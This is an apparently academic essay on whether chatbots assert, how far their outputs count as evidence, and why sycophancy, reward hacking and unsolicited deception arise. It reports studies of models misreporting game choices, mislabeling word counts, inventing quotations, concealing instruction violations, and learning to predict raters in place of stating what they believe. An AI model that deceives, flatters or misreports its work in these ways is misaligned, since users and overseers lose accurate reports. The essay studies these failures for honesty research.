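A 2025 forum essay, *LLM-generated text is not testimony*, adds that an asserter has to be open to questioning. ChatGPT readily answered Guinzburg's questions. When she pointed out the invented quotations, it said that it could usually read Medium posts but had failed to open one on Substack. It explained and retracted, as asserters do, but its explanation was also wrong, because it hadn't read the Medium posts either. A human speaker's explanation is useful because it normally draws on what the speaker did.

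In *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, Almotahari (2025) argues on ethical grounds that present language models can't assert, the same conclusion Butlin and Viebahn reach. Grice's cooperative speaker takes her partner's goal properly into account when she decides what to say, and acts accordingly. Almotahari calls this discursive respect. He argues that anyone who receives it in a joint activity ought to return it, or she is free riding. We don't owe language models such respect, so they can't have it for us, and they aren't cooperative speakers. Assertion, as he uses the word, requires the ability to pass on knowledge the way cooperative speakers do, which present models therefore lack.

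A defender of chatbot assertion might reply that the conclusion follows only if acting on someone's goals is enough to earn respect. Suppose a system reliably fits its answers to the user's needs, but nothing can be good or bad for it. It is hard to see how the user wrongs it by giving nothing back. If we owe reciprocity only to things with interests, the argument from respect depends on much the same point as the thermometer example. Almotahari also acknowledges that his use of "assertion" is partly a terminological decision.

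Williams and Bayne neither fully accept nor fully reject the view that chatbots make assertions. They look at how people develop the capacity to assert and conclude that chatbots are "proto-assertors", at the edge of the practice. Leighton, in *Do LLMs Speak?*, also takes a middle position, distinguishing between responding to norms and owning them. A chatbot can adjust its claims when someone corrects it without treating them as commitments for which others may hold it to account. This seems the most useful description for the student. She can test whether the chatbot corrects itself when she shows it a mistake, but she shouldn't assume that it has anything to lose by being wrong.

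### Could someone else be asserting it?

Philip Nickel suggested in 2013 that machines speak as proxies. Williams and Bayne retell his example of a father who sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour. When she asks for it, the father is the one making the request.

This fits some chatbot output well. If a shop's instructions to its chatbot include "We accept returns for 30 days" and the chatbot repeats it, the shop is plausibly asserting it. The sentence is then evidence of the shop's policy but almost no evidence of the model's beliefs. Similarly, Leighton points out that a user who has a chatbot draft an email brings her own communicative aims to the email.

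The student's case is different, because nobody at the company that built the chatbot has seen her proof. Williams and Bayne object that a proxy normally has an obvious principal, like the father. Stone and Stojnić observe that engineers design chatbots without designing the content of each output. Löhr (2025) argues in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* that treating chatbots as proxies leaves gaps in responsibility for what they say. He thinks we must either deny that they speak or broaden our notion of responsibility.

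### The network, the character and the role

Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, argues instead that the speaker is a fictional character. He starts from ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's early chatbot, which played a psychotherapist called DOCTOR by turning users' remarks into questions. Weizenbaum thought that people who confided in DOCTOR were deluded. Mallory thinks they could have been playing along, as an audience does when an actor stabs Caesar with a banana. On his view, the chatbot's outputs are literally meaningless but have meaning within the make-believe.

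People can learn about the real world from make-believe. For example, someone who hears that Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot learns where the town is by imagining Italy as a boot. Williams and Bayne reject fictionalism as an account of chatbot assertion, and anyone persuaded by Stone and Stojnić has less need of it. The distinction between a program and its character is still useful, because "the model believes the proof is correct" could be about the network, the character that post-training has given the chatbot, or a role that a prompt has set.

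Suppose the student wants to know whether the network represents her proof as correct, and begins at even odds. She could get the sentence "Your proof is correct" in each of these ways:

- She asks for a scene in which a kind tutor reassures a pupil, and pastes in her proof as the pupil's. The scene calls for praise, so the model writes the sentence 98% of the time whatever the network represents. The likelihood ratio is 1 and she stays at 50%.
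- She asks the chatbot in its ordinary, encouraging character. With the flatterer's earlier rates of 95% and 60%, she moves to about 61%.
- She tells it to play a hostile referee. It now writes the sentence 70% of the time when the network represents the proof as correct and 7% when it doesn't. The ratio is 10 and she moves to about 91%.

The numbers are invented, but they show that a statement made in a role can still be evidence. The plot dictates the tutor's verdict, whereas the referee's depends on how the network evaluates the proof. In a comment on *LLM-generated text is not testimony*, a reader recalls a live role-playing game in which the players had to solve a real logic puzzle for their characters to work out a fictional system of magic.

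In her ordinary conversation, the student may be hearing a belief that only the character holds. If the network registers an error and the encouraging character never mentions it, then "it believes my proof is correct" is true only of the character, just as "DOCTOR is concerned about its patients" was. Statements about the speaker need particular care. A helpful editor would tell Guinzburg "I'll know by reading them", so the character can say this even though the system has read nothing.

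### Moore's paradox as a test

If models understood what assertion requires of a speaker, that might be some reason to hold them to those requirements. Zheng and colleagues used Moore's sentence "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" to test whether models understand this. They tested 11 open-weight models from the Qwen3.5, K2-Horizon and Gemma 4 families, and Claude Haiku 5.5, each with and without step-by-step reasoning.

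The researchers took 200 simple propositions, such as "The side gate is closed", and gave each one three endings: "but I don't believe that" (Moore's sentences), "but that's okay" and "but it isn't" (contradictions). They told the models that a woman called Robin had sincerely made the statement and asked whether the statement made sense. Overall the models accepted the "okay" sentences most often, Moore's sentences less often and the contradictions least often, the same order in which people rank them. Haiku with reasoning was the only exception. Rewording the sentences or inserting other material didn't make any model family accept them more often, so the models weren't just reacting to a familiar string of words.

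In the reading-aloud condition, Robin reads "The side gate is closed" from a classroom worksheet and adds "but I don't believe that" as her own comment. The table gives the average change in acceptance, in percentage points, when the classroom replaced a sincere statement:

| What Robin says | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Moore's sentence, with the first half read from the worksheet | +53 | +40 |
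| The "but that's okay" sentence | +6 | +15 |
| "It's my turn, but I don't believe that", which isn't on the worksheet | −4 | +10 |

The classroom setting alone would have raised all three by similar amounts. Most models were evidently responding to whether Robin was reading or asserting.

Zheng and colleagues then asked whether the language models reach these judgements by reasoning about the speaker, as listeners do in the Rational Speech Act model. They described 12 situations that differed in the facts and in Robin's evidence, beliefs and purpose. For 50 of the propositions, each language model rated how likely Robin was to say each of four sentences in each situation, which showed what it predicted a speaker would say. Separately, it rated how likely each situation was after hearing each sentence, which showed what it predicted a listener would infer.

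As speakers, the Qwen, Gemma and Haiku models fitted the belief norm best. In the skywalk case, Robin has evidence that the skywalk is safe but doesn't believe it, and these models predicted that she would say it isn't safe. The K2 models fitted the justification norm equally well when they reasoned.

Most of the models gave inconsistent answers as speaker and listener. When they rated what Robin would say, many ruled out Moore's sentence in the skywalk situation, but when they were given the sentence, they treated that situation as quite possible. Without reasoning, listeners accepted between 2% and 34% of the situations that the same models had ruled out as speakers, depending on the model family. With reasoning, the range was 27% to 58%. The opposite error, rejecting a situation in which the speaker would have said the sentence, changed much less.

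When Robin's statement came without any context, the models rejected it by citing a rule in 70% of their written reasoning traces, either naming Moore's paradox or stating that sincere assertion implies belief. None of the traces contained reasoning from Robin's evidence and beliefs to what she could assert. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the paradox as a fact about sentences rather than as a requirement on speakers, though they caution that a trace may not reflect the computation behind an answer.

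Some of the mismatch may come from the scoring. The researchers treated a sentence as ruled out when its rating fell below a cutoff, which varied by model from 4% to 15%. But an unlikely remark can still be informative once someone has made it. Suppose a model gives Moore's sentence a 4% chance on the skywalk and 10% in the classroom, with a cutoff of 5%. The sentence then counts as ruled out on the skywalk. Yet if those were the only two possibilities and were equally likely beforehand, a perfectly consistent listener who heard the sentence would give the skywalk a probability of 4 ÷ 14, or about 29%. The scoring probably doesn't explain why reasoning made the mismatch so much larger.

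Even if the conclusion is right, it concerns how models judge Robin. The study didn't test whether a model believes its own claims. Just as people follow rules of grammar they can't explain, a model could in principle assert only what it believes while judging Robin by a rule from a textbook. A model could also reason about Robin without error and still tell the student that a flawed proof is correct. The result does give reason not to infer, from a chatbot's good explanation of why assertion requires belief, that its own assertions meet the requirement. To test whether they do, researchers would have to compare the model's claims with a separate measure of its beliefs.

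### Evidence without assertion

Even if chatbots don't assert anything, their outputs can be evidence. Almotahari suggests that language models might be like reliable clocks, which are indicators rather than informants. An informant tells us something, while an indicator lets us find something out by observing it. Mallory compares chatbots with scientific instruments, and even Hattiangadi and Schoubye, who consider the outputs meaningless, accept that people can gain knowledge from them.

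Someone who treats a chatbot as an instrument can't take its word for anything, or reason that it would have mentioned a problem if it had known of one. She has to rely on how its outputs have varied with the thing she wants to know about. A fuel gauge is good evidence that the tank is half full because the needle moves with the fuel, even though the gauge doesn't assert anything.

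## Allowing for what the speaker gains by saying it

Someone selling a car might gain if a buyer believes the tank is full, while the fuel gauge gains nothing, so a sensible buyer gives less weight to the seller's "I filled it up yesterday" than to the gauge. Grice's hearer doesn't allow for what the speaker might gain, because she assumes that the speaker shares her purpose.

### Why people leave things deniable

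People often hint at things they could say plainly. Pinker, Nowak and Lee, in *The logic of indirect speech* (2008), find this puzzling on Grice's picture. Hints are inefficient and easy to misunderstand, and two people who wanted exactly the same thing would have little use for them. Their explanation is that conversation mixes cooperation with conflict. In their main example, a police officer stops a driver for running a red light. The driver would like to bribe him but doesn't know whether he is corrupt:

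| What the driver says | If the officer is corrupt | If the officer is honest |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Ticket | Ticket |
| "If you let me go without a ticket, I'll pay you $50" | Goes free | Arrest for bribery |
| "So maybe the best thing would be to take care of it here" | Goes free | Ticket |

Suppose the bribe costs the driver $50, a ticket $200 and an arrest $5,000, and half of all officers are honest. Silence costs him $200. On average, the open offer costs $2,525 and the hint costs $125. The open offer would cost less than silence only if fewer than about 3% of officers were honest.

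The hint can protect the driver even from an honest officer who understands it. Innocent drivers make similar remarks, so the officer would struggle to prove that this one was a bribe, and a failed arrest could get him into trouble. Hints also protect people from embarrassment. Pinker and his co-authors mention a restaurant critic who set out to bribe his way to a table but ended up saying things like "I was wondering if you might have a cancellation", although the worst he risked was a refusal. In *Rationales for Indirect Speech*, Lee and Pinker describe the general case, in which a speaker wants deniability because he doesn't know whether the hearer is cooperative or antagonistic.

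The test report from earlier fits this pattern if we replace the agent with a human contractor. He has run three of the ten tests, and he gets paid when a manager accepts the software. If he says "All ten tests pass" and she checks, he could lose the contract. If he admits that he skipped seven, he gets paid later. If he says "The tests I ran pass", he gets paid if she doesn't ask about the rest, and if she does, he can truthfully say that he never claimed to have run them. A manager who allows for his interests should take that sentence as a sign that he hasn't run all ten, because a contractor who had run them would have good reason to say so.

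However, distrust doesn't stop listeners from reading a statement in the ordinary way. *Does It Matter What Is Said and Who Said It?* points out that implicatures arise even in courtroom examinations, where neither side expects the other to be helpful. The manager has to notice the gap and ask about it.

### How much a biased speaker can convey

Most speakers share some of their hearers' interests but not all of them. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) modelled a speaker of this kind, who knows something the hearer doesn't. The hearer acts on what he says, and her action affects them both. They worked out how much he can convey when his choice of message affects him only through what she does in response.

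Suppose a tutor has read a student's draft and knows its quality, θ, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. After hearing him, she settles on her own rating of the draft, a, and plans her revision around it. The usual payoffs, which MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* sets out, are:

Student: −(a − θ)²

Tutor: −(a − θ − b)²

She does best when her rating equals the draft's quality, but he does best when her rating exceeds the quality by b, his bias, because he thinks a little too much confidence will keep her working. Suppose b is 0.1.

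His incentive to exaggerate means he can't credibly report exact values. If she took his numbers at face value, he would rate a draft worth 0.5 at 0.6. She would foresee that and subtract 0.1, so he would say 0.7 instead. Whatever correction she applies, he gains by reporting a slightly higher number.

Vaguer language does better. Suppose he says "needs work" for drafts below some dividing point t and "good" for drafts above it. A student who understands this will rate the draft at the middle of the range he has indicated, which is t/2 after "needs work" and (1 + t)/2 after "good". To find t, we can follow the derivation in Dean (2017), in *Cheap Talk*. At the dividing point the tutor must be indifferent between the two messages, so the rating he wants, t + b, must lie halfway between the two ratings she might give:

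t + b = ½ × [t/2 + (1 + t)/2], which gives t = 1/2 − 2b

With a bias of 0.1, t is 0.3, and her rating is either 0.15 or 0.65. If a draft is worth 0.2, the tutor would like her to rate it 0.3. "Needs work" leads to a rating 0.15 below that, while "good" leads to one 0.35 above it, so he tells the truth because the only exaggeration available is too large.

A third word wouldn't help. The same condition at each dividing point makes every range 4b wider than the one below it. With three ranges and a bias of 0.1, the second would have to be 0.4 wider than the first and the third 0.8 wider, which is already more than the whole scale. In general, N messages can work only if 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1. The table shows the most that the tutor can convey at different levels of bias:

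| Bias | Usable messages | Dividing points | Fall in the student's average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No limit | Exact reports work | 100% |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13 and 0.47 | 81% |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.3 | 63% |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.1 | 27% |
| 0.25 or more | None | None | 0% |

With a bias of 0.1, the tutor's criticism is much more precise than his praise, since "needs work" covers only the bottom 0.3 of the scale and "good" covers the other 0.7. The flattering model's criticism was better evidence than its praise for a similar reason. The student loses detail, but her ratings are still right on average. The tutor is worse off too. If she could trust exact reports from him, her rating would always miss the one he wants by 0.1, so the average squared miss would be 0.01. With only two words, the average squared miss is about 0.04.

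Even this much communication isn't guaranteed. If the student ignores everything the tutor says, he has no reason to choose his words carefully, and if he doesn't, she is right to ignore them. The words have no effect by themselves in this model, and Dean remarks that the names of football teams would serve just as well.

The prospects are even worse if the tutor wants the highest rating he can get, whatever the draft is worth. If one message led to a higher rating than another, he would never send the other, so all the messages he uses must lead to the same rating.

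### When lying or misleading has a price

Most people dislike lying, and some lies are illegal, so talk is rarely quite free. Bertomeu and Cheynel (2026), in *Truth and Deception*, ask whether an organisation should punish false statements or misleading ones. Their speaker always wants the hearer's estimate to be higher, but he may have to pay two kinds of cost:

payoff = hearer's estimate − (c/2) × (report − literally correct report)² − (e/2) × (hearer's estimate − speaker's own estimate)²

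The size of the lying cost depends on c, and the size of the deception cost depends on e. The two costs differ because language is imperfect. On a CV, for instance, the literally correct report might be a list of grades, which only roughly reflect ability. An applicant with unlucky grades could give a truer impression by overstating them.

To see the effect, suppose that the speaker knows the true state exactly, and that the state and the random error in the literal language each have a variance of 1. Solving the model's equations for four cases gives:

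| Lying cost c | Deception cost e | Average exaggeration | Share of the hearer's uncertainty that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 10 | 1 | 0.05 | 48% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.62 | 28% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 9.10 | 1% |

When the speaker faces a penalty only for lying, his report carries all the defects of the literal language, and a larger penalty reduces his exaggeration without telling the hearer anything more. A penalty for deceiving the hearer gives him a reason to correct those defects. With that penalty in place, as the penalty for lying shrinks towards zero, the report becomes almost perfectly informative and wildly exaggerated. The hearer isn't fooled, because she knows how much he exaggerates and subtracts it. Readers of job references do something similar when they know that every referee in a field writes "outstanding". But if the penalty for lying is exactly zero, nothing ties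 the report to the facts and this kind of communication breaks down.

The exaggeration is harmless only because the hearer knows exactly what the speaker gains. In an extension of the model where the hearer doesn't know this, Bertomeu and Cheynel find that lying costs can also improve communication, by reducing the confusion that the hidden motive causes. A chatbot's users are probably closer to this second case, since they seldom know how strongly its training favoured praise.

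Punishing false sentences may not be enough for a developer who wants informative reports from a coding agent, because the agent wouldn't be punished for a true but uninformative sentence such as "The tests I ran pass."

### What takes the place of interests in a model

Pre-training rewards a model for predicting the next token, so the reward doesn't depend on what a reader believes or does afterward. The model may still write slanted sentences, because many of the people who wrote its training text had something to gain. If a prompt looks like the start of a car advertisement, the likely continuation praises the car. A prompt that looks like the start of a mechanic's report should remove much of that slant.

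Post-training on human ratings can also bias what a model says. Suppose raters judging a model's comments on proofs can't follow the proofs, and rate praise 8 out of 10 and criticism 6 whether or not the proof is sound. Training will then make praise more likely for sound and flawed proofs alike. Raters who could follow the proofs would mark down false praise, which would weaken or reverse the effect. So the student has most reason to doubt praise when her proof is too hard for the people who rated such answers.

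OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes how this can happen in practice. The reward in reinforcement learning has to combine many considerations, including correctness, helpfulness, safety and what users tend to prefer. The company says its research on sycophancy (flattery) showed that models can become overly agreeable when the preference signal is too strong, and its work on invented facts showed that some datasets reward a confident guess more than an honest admission of uncertainty. For example, a test might give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 20% chance of being right then earns 0.2 points on average by guessing and none by admitting its doubt, so training on these scores teaches it to sound sure when it isn't.

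In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asked for a letter from a famous chef, with sentences alternating between 12 and 18 words. The model put a word count in brackets after each sentence. The three sentences OpenAI quotes are labeled 12, 18 and 12, but they have 11, 19 and 20 words. A grader who trusted the labels would have given the letter full marks.

These examples don't settle whether flattery is insincere. The experiment by Shapira and colleagues suggested that a user's opinion may change what the model itself represents as true.

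Models also respond to rewards that they only read about in a prompt. Taylor and Bergen (2025), in *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, had 18 models play simple games for points. In the main version, the model chose option A or B, sent the other player a message in its own words, and then the other player chose. The model scored only if the choices matched, and the other player scored only if they differed, so the model could gain by misreporting its choice. In one illustration, a model that had picked A wrote, "I've decided to choose B," although nobody had told it to deceive.

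Taylor and Bergen compared this with a game in which both players did best by coordinating, one in which nobody could win any points, and one in which the other player had already chosen, so the message could make no difference. Every model misreported its choice in at least some conditions. Models generally misreported more often when it was useful, and those that reasoned better tended to misreport more. The models included GPT-4 Turbo and the Claude 3 family, which are now old, and the study doesn't show how much post-training contributed. A game with opposed players may also prompt bluffing in a way that a request to check a proof does not. But the study does show that a model's messages can depend on what a false message would achieve.

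### Whose interests are they?

One might object that none of these interests are the model's. The company wants satisfied customers and the raters like pleasant answers, but the model may not want anything.

Anything that makes a model tell a student "Your proof is correct" more often when it doesn't represent the proof as correct lowers the likelihood ratio, whoever stands to gain. Similarly, if a butcher jams his scale so that anything over 600 grams shows as a kilogram, a customer can't tell from the reading how much meat she is buying, even though the scale has no stake in the price. Taylor and Bergen's definition of deception, which borrows from research on animal behaviour, requires only that a receiver acts on a false message and that one can describe the sender as benefiting. It therefore covers senders that intend nothing, such as an orchid that looks like a female wasp.

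The objection matters more when hearers begin to make allowances. If the butcher's scale always showed 100 grams too much, customers could subtract 100 grams and the error would stay the same. The tutor would change his reports if hearers discounted them, which is why exact reports from him are useless. A model's weights stay fixed between rounds of training, so until the next round a careful user could measure how readily it gives praise and discount accordingly, as with the scale. But if users come to hear mild praise as criticism and rate it lower, the next round may push the model towards stronger praise. The company, its users and the model would then together behave like the tutor, even if the model wanted nothing.

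### Paying people to report what they believe

Economists and statisticians have a way to remove a forecaster's reason to exaggerate. They pay her according to a proper scoring rule, a formula under which she expects to earn most by reporting her true credence, meaning the probability she really gives to a claim. In the version that Herrmann and Levinstein describe, based on the Brier score, someone who reports a probability x receives:

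$1 − (1 − x)² if the claim turns out true

$1 − x² if it turns out false

Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 70% chance of rain. If she reports 0.7, she receives 91 cents if it rains and 51 cents if it doesn't, so she expects 0.7 × 91 + 0.3 × 51 = 79 cents. If she reports 0.9 to sound more impressive, she expects 75 cents. If she claims to be certain, she expects 70 cents. In general, a report that differs from her belief by some amount lowers her expected payment, in dollars, by the square of that amount.

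A simpler scheme that paid x dollars if it rained and 1 − x if it didn't would encourage her to exaggerate, because she would expect 70 cents for claiming certainty and only 58 for the honest report.

Other rewards can lead her to misreport her credence even under the good rule. Suppose her station also pays her a bonus of 20 cents times x, because viewers like confident forecasts of rain. Her best report is then her true credence plus 0.1, up to a maximum of 1, so she says 0.8 when her credence is 0.7. A viewer who knew about the bonus could recover her credence by subtracting 0.1 from any forecast below 1, but a forecast of 1 could mean any credence from 0.9 up.

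Herrmann and Levinstein think such payments don't work for language models. We can promise a model a dollar, but it can't receive the money, and it isn't clear that it would care about money even if it had a bank account. They conclude that researchers should look for a model's beliefs in its internal states.

A developer could treat reward during training as something like payment, since it changes the model's weights, and use the Brier formula as the reward on questions with known answers. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, explain why this is a different problem. A scoring rule gives someone whose goals are already fixed a reason to be honest when she will be paid, whereas training shapes the goals themselves. The finished model gets no reward for answering a user, so the user needs its honesty to carry over to questions that nobody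 is scoring, including those whose answers nobody knew during training.

### Rewarding answers that look right

Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu posed this problem in 2021 and called it eliciting latent knowledge. The aim is to train a model that, when asked, reports what it believes about latent facts, meaning those its developers can't observe directly.

Friedl and colleagues give the example of a model that learns to judge whether pieces of computer code are correct. A human engineer supplies the answers, and on the training examples he is always right. A model could get full marks either by saying whether it thinks the code is correct or by predicting what the engineer would say. If the code has a flaw too subtle for the engineer to find, the first kind of model says that the code is faulty, while the second says that it is fine. The second may also have detected the flaw, but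 it gives the answer the engineer would give.

Friedl and colleagues call this second model an evaluation simulator, and prove that a broad class of training methods can't rule it out. Their main theorem assumes the following:

- Each question asks for the value of one variable, such as whether the code is correct. The developers and the model divide the world into the same variables, and both understand which one the question is about.
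- An honest answer is the value that the model considers most probable.
- The evaluator rewards the answer that it thinks most likely to be right. It makes no mistakes in training, but there are other circumstances in which it would.
- Training is indifferent between models that do as well as possible in the training environment, so it may produce any of them.

Under these assumptions, training may produce the evaluation simulator instead of an honest model. In the proof, both models earn the highest reward on everything in training, so a method based only on training performance has no basis for choosing the honest one.

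The effect of an evaluator's mistakes in training depends on whether the model can predict them. An engineer who mislabels code at random when he is tired may do no harm, because a model can't predict his errors and may still do best by giving its own view. An engineer who always misses the same kind of bug is worse, because a model that learns to predict his mistakes gets more reward for repeating them than for correcting them. Friedl and colleagues prove that if the model can learn to predict the mistakes, and some further technical conditions hold, every model that performs as well as possible in all circumstances is an evaluation simulator.

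They also conclude that a sufficiently capable model with enough information will be right whenever it is honest, so rewarding true answers rewards honesty on questions where developers can recognise the truth.

The main theorem shows that training may produce a simulator, but not how often it will. The result depends heavily on the assumption of indifference, whereas real training methods favour some solutions over others. If they reliably favoured honest answers over predictions of an engineer's opinion, the theorem wouldn't apply. Showing that they do would require evidence other than honest behaviour in training, since the simulator behaves the same way there. The theorem also doesn't rule out methods that use more than the model's behaviour. Friedl and colleagues suggest that future work could base feedback on what researchers find inside the model.

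The worry for the student is that "Your proof is correct" might mean something like "A rater would find no mistake in this." The second statement is useful to her if her proof is easy to check.

### A separate reward for owning up

OpenAI tried to remove the incentive instead. Its researchers trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to produce a second output, called a confession, when a system message asks for one after the main answer. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, reports whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and that score never affects the reward for the main answer. After the chef's letter, the model's confession reported that the letter had not met the word counts.

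In Crawford and Sobel's terms, this is an attempt to open a second channel in which the speaker's bias is close to zero. Willison (2026) quotes Boaz Barak and colleagues at OpenAI, who compare it to an "anonymous tip line". The model can collect a reward for reporting its misconduct and, unlike someone who turns himself in to the police, still keep the reward it got from the misconduct.

In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. Under OpenAI's definition, this seems to be a share of all cases, including those in which the model followed its instructions. To judge how far to trust a report of no violations, we need the share of violations that the model concealed, which depends on how often it broke its instructions. If it did so in half the cases, it concealed about 9% of its violations, but if it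 did so in a tenth of them, it concealed 44%. The lower figure is probably more accurate, because the tests were meant to make the model misbehave often and OpenAI says that it is very likely to confess when it does.

The confession reward also comes from an evaluator that can be wrong, so the impossibility theorem raises the same doubt about it. The model might learn to write whatever the evaluator will accept. In one experiment, OpenAI used a weak model to judge both the main answers and the confessions. Over time, the weak judge rated the main answers higher while a stronger evaluator rated them lower. Over the same period, the confessions became more accurate, and by the end the model admitted nearly all of its violations. OpenAI's explanation is that a true account backed by evidence is usually easier to produce than a consistent false one that the judge will accept.

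That is some evidence that this kind of training tends to favour honesty, though the theorem allows that it might not. The researchers could detect this tendency because a stronger evaluator could check the answers. Where no evaluator can check them, they would have to assume that the same tendency holds. OpenAI describes the work as a proof of concept that used relatively little computation and data.

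Most of the failures to confess came from confusion. The instructions were ambiguous, or the model hadn't realised it had made a mistake, as might happen if it missed the error in the student's proof. Those reports were inaccurate but may have been honest, and a reader would still have learned from them what the model thought it had done.

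## Choosing what would count as the model's belief

If we call one of those confessions honest but inaccurate, we are saying that the model believed its own mistaken account. Philosophers disagree about what a belief is, and so about what would make that claim true.

Suppose a coding agent looks after a company's files. Whenever anyone asks, it says, "The nightly backup works." But before it changes anything, it makes its own copy of the files on another disk, even when this takes five hours, as if the backup didn't work.

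### Three theories and one agent

Representational theories identify beliefs with internal states, as the thin definition of belief given earlier does. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein discuss the conditions philosophers have placed on such states, such as carrying information about the world and helping to cause behaviour. They think that language models meet these conditions, but find the evidence inconclusive on whether models' dispositions to act are also steady enough for the models to count as having beliefs and desires.

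A state can carry information, or even represent something, without being a belief. Tracks in the snow carry information about the local wildlife, but the snow doesn't know anything (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, *Are Language Models Rational?*, 2024). Someone who imagines that she is the head chef at a French restaurant represents herself as one, but she has made no mistake if she isn't, whereas someone who believes it has. Hofweber and colleagues argue that pre-training gives a model's states only the job of predicting text, so even an accurate picture of the world inside such a model wouldn't consist of beliefs. Post-training that rewards truthful answers could give the states the further job of being true. Hofweber and colleagues admit that human raters may reward only what they think is true. The same gap between the truth and the rater's opinion allows training to produce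 a model that predicts that opinion.

On a representational theory, researchers would find out what the agent believes by looking for a state that represents the backup as working or failing, and seeing what that state does. If the state represents the backup as failing, and this is why the agent makes copies, then the agent believes the backup fails, even though it always says the backup works. On this theory, there is no minimum rate at which speech and belief must agree, so the likelihood ratio for "The backup works" could have any value and has to be measured.

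The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel defends a dispositional account of belief. Roughly, to believe that the backup works is to be disposed to act, speak, reason and feel as we would expect a believer to. Such a person would say that it works when asked, rely on it, and be surprised if it failed. The agent is a mixed case, like a man who insists that flying is safe but drives everywhere. It is disposed to say that the backup works but not to rely on it, so neither "it believes this" nor "it doesn't" describes it well.

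On this account, being disposed to say the words is part of having the belief, not just a symptom of it. A developer still has to find out whether the agent has the other parts. She would also struggle to call the agent a liar, since lying requires a fairly clear belief that the statement is false. The accusation would be more reasonable if the agent also wrote "don't rely on the backup" in its private notes and warned other agents about it.

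For an interpretationist, a system's beliefs and desires are whatever best explains its behaviour as a whole. Robert Stalnaker links the two in a formula that Goldstein and Levinstein quote. Put simply, someone believes P if she tends to act in ways that would get her what she wants in a world where P and her other beliefs are true.

What we can infer about the agent's beliefs from its copying therefore depends on what it wants. Suppose it wants only to save working time, and losing the files would mean ten hours of extra work. If copying takes one minute, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of the backup failing is above 1 in 600, so even an agent that is 99% sure of the backup would do it. If copying takes five hours, it is worthwhile only if the backup is more likely to fail than to work. In that case, the best explanation is probably that the agent expects the backup to fail and also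 wants to reassure people. If someone had ordered the agent to make copies every time, we could infer almost nothing about its beliefs from the copying.

In Donald Davidson's version of interpretationism, a speaker can be insincere only if most of what he says is sincere. His interpreter starts without knowing what his words mean and has only his behaviour to go on. She has to work out his meanings and beliefs together, so she assumes that he is right about most plain matters, such as whether it is raining. If he says a certain sentence whenever it rains, she will take it to mean that it is raining. She has no reason to translate it as "It is dry" and conclude that he lies every time.

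That limit doesn't help the student much, because it applies to a model's speech as a whole. A model could be sincere about capitals, dates and chemistry, but insincere whenever it praises someone's work. Also, nearly everything a chatbot without tools does is speech, so Davidson's interpreter has little to compare with its words, though she would have more to compare if the model were an agent that edits files.

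David Lewis allowed his interpreter to use every physical fact about the system. As Chalmers explains, this makes room for evidence about internal mechanisms, which Davidson's version excludes. On Davidson's view, two agents that would behave identically in every situation must have the same beliefs, but Lewis's interpreter might find a difference between them. According to Herrmann and Levinstein, Lewis also had a different idea of charity, on which we should attribute to someone even the mistakes we would have made with their evidence and training. If the agent has read a log that wrongly records a backup as failed, Lewis's interpreter has a reason to think the agent believes the backup failed, whatever it tells people.

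### Why look inside?

In *Real Sparks of Artificial Intelligence and the Importance of Inner Interpretability*, Grzankowski (2024) argues that behaviour is weaker evidence about a language model than about a child or a crow. He criticises a 2023 study in which Microsoft researchers gave GPT-4 tasks inspired by psychology and concluded that it showed "sparks" of general intelligence. When a child passes a reasoning test, we infer that she thinks much as an adult does, partly because we know that her brain is similar to an adult's. We have no such knowledge about a language model, which was also trained on a large part of the internet.

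Good performance can also have a surprising cause. A horse called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic by tapping his hoof, until investigators found that he got the answers right only when the questioner knew them. He was reacting to small, unintended cues. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply for every point in every possible conversation. It would pass any test of conversation just by looking up its replies.

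Nobody could build Block's machine, because even with only twenty sensible replies at each of fifty turns, it would have to store about 10⁶⁵ conversations, far more than there are atoms in the Earth. The example is much more relevant to what belief is than to what current models are doing. Grzankowski accepts that language models are more flexible than a script, but he still worries that what their internal states represent might not explain what those states do.

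Grzankowski uses an idea from Fred Dretske to explain what this would involve. Suppose an animal is reliably in a certain brain state when there is fruit overhead. If it reaches up in that state, it gets fed, so learning strengthens the link between the state and reaching because the state indicates fruit. On Dretske's view, the state now represents fruit, and this helps to explain why the animal reaches. A thermostat has a similar link between temperature and heating, but only because an engineer put it there. Training could create representations in a network as learning does in the animal, and Grzankowski thinks researchers have to look inside the network to see whether it has.

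### Four standards for a belief-like state

Herrmann and Levinstein offer four standards that such a search could use. A state can meet each of them to a greater or lesser degree:

- Accuracy: the state should mostly mark true claims as true, on questions where we would expect the model to know the answer. A state that tracked how pleasant a sentence sounds would fail, because it would mark "Smoking causes cancer" as false.
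- Coherence: its verdicts should fit together when someone negates, combines or rewords sentences. A state that marked both "Paris is the capital of France" and "Paris is not the capital of France" as true would fail.
- Uniformity: researchers should be able to read it in the same way across different subjects. A state that marked truth when the model compared numbers, but not when it located cities, would fail.
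- Use: the model should rely on it to decide what to write. Suppose researchers altered the state so that it marked "Umbrellas help keep people dry" as false, then asked the model what to take out in the rain. If nothing they altered ever changed its advice, the state would fail.

Meeting one standard isn't enough. Herrmann and Levinstein found in earlier work that some probes with over 80% accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% when the test included sentences with "not". Even a state that meets the standards of both accuracy and coherence might track something other than truth, such as what is true and easy to check online, or what most Westerners believe. These match the truth on nearly every question that researchers can use as a test, but differ from it on the questions where we would most like to know what a model believes.

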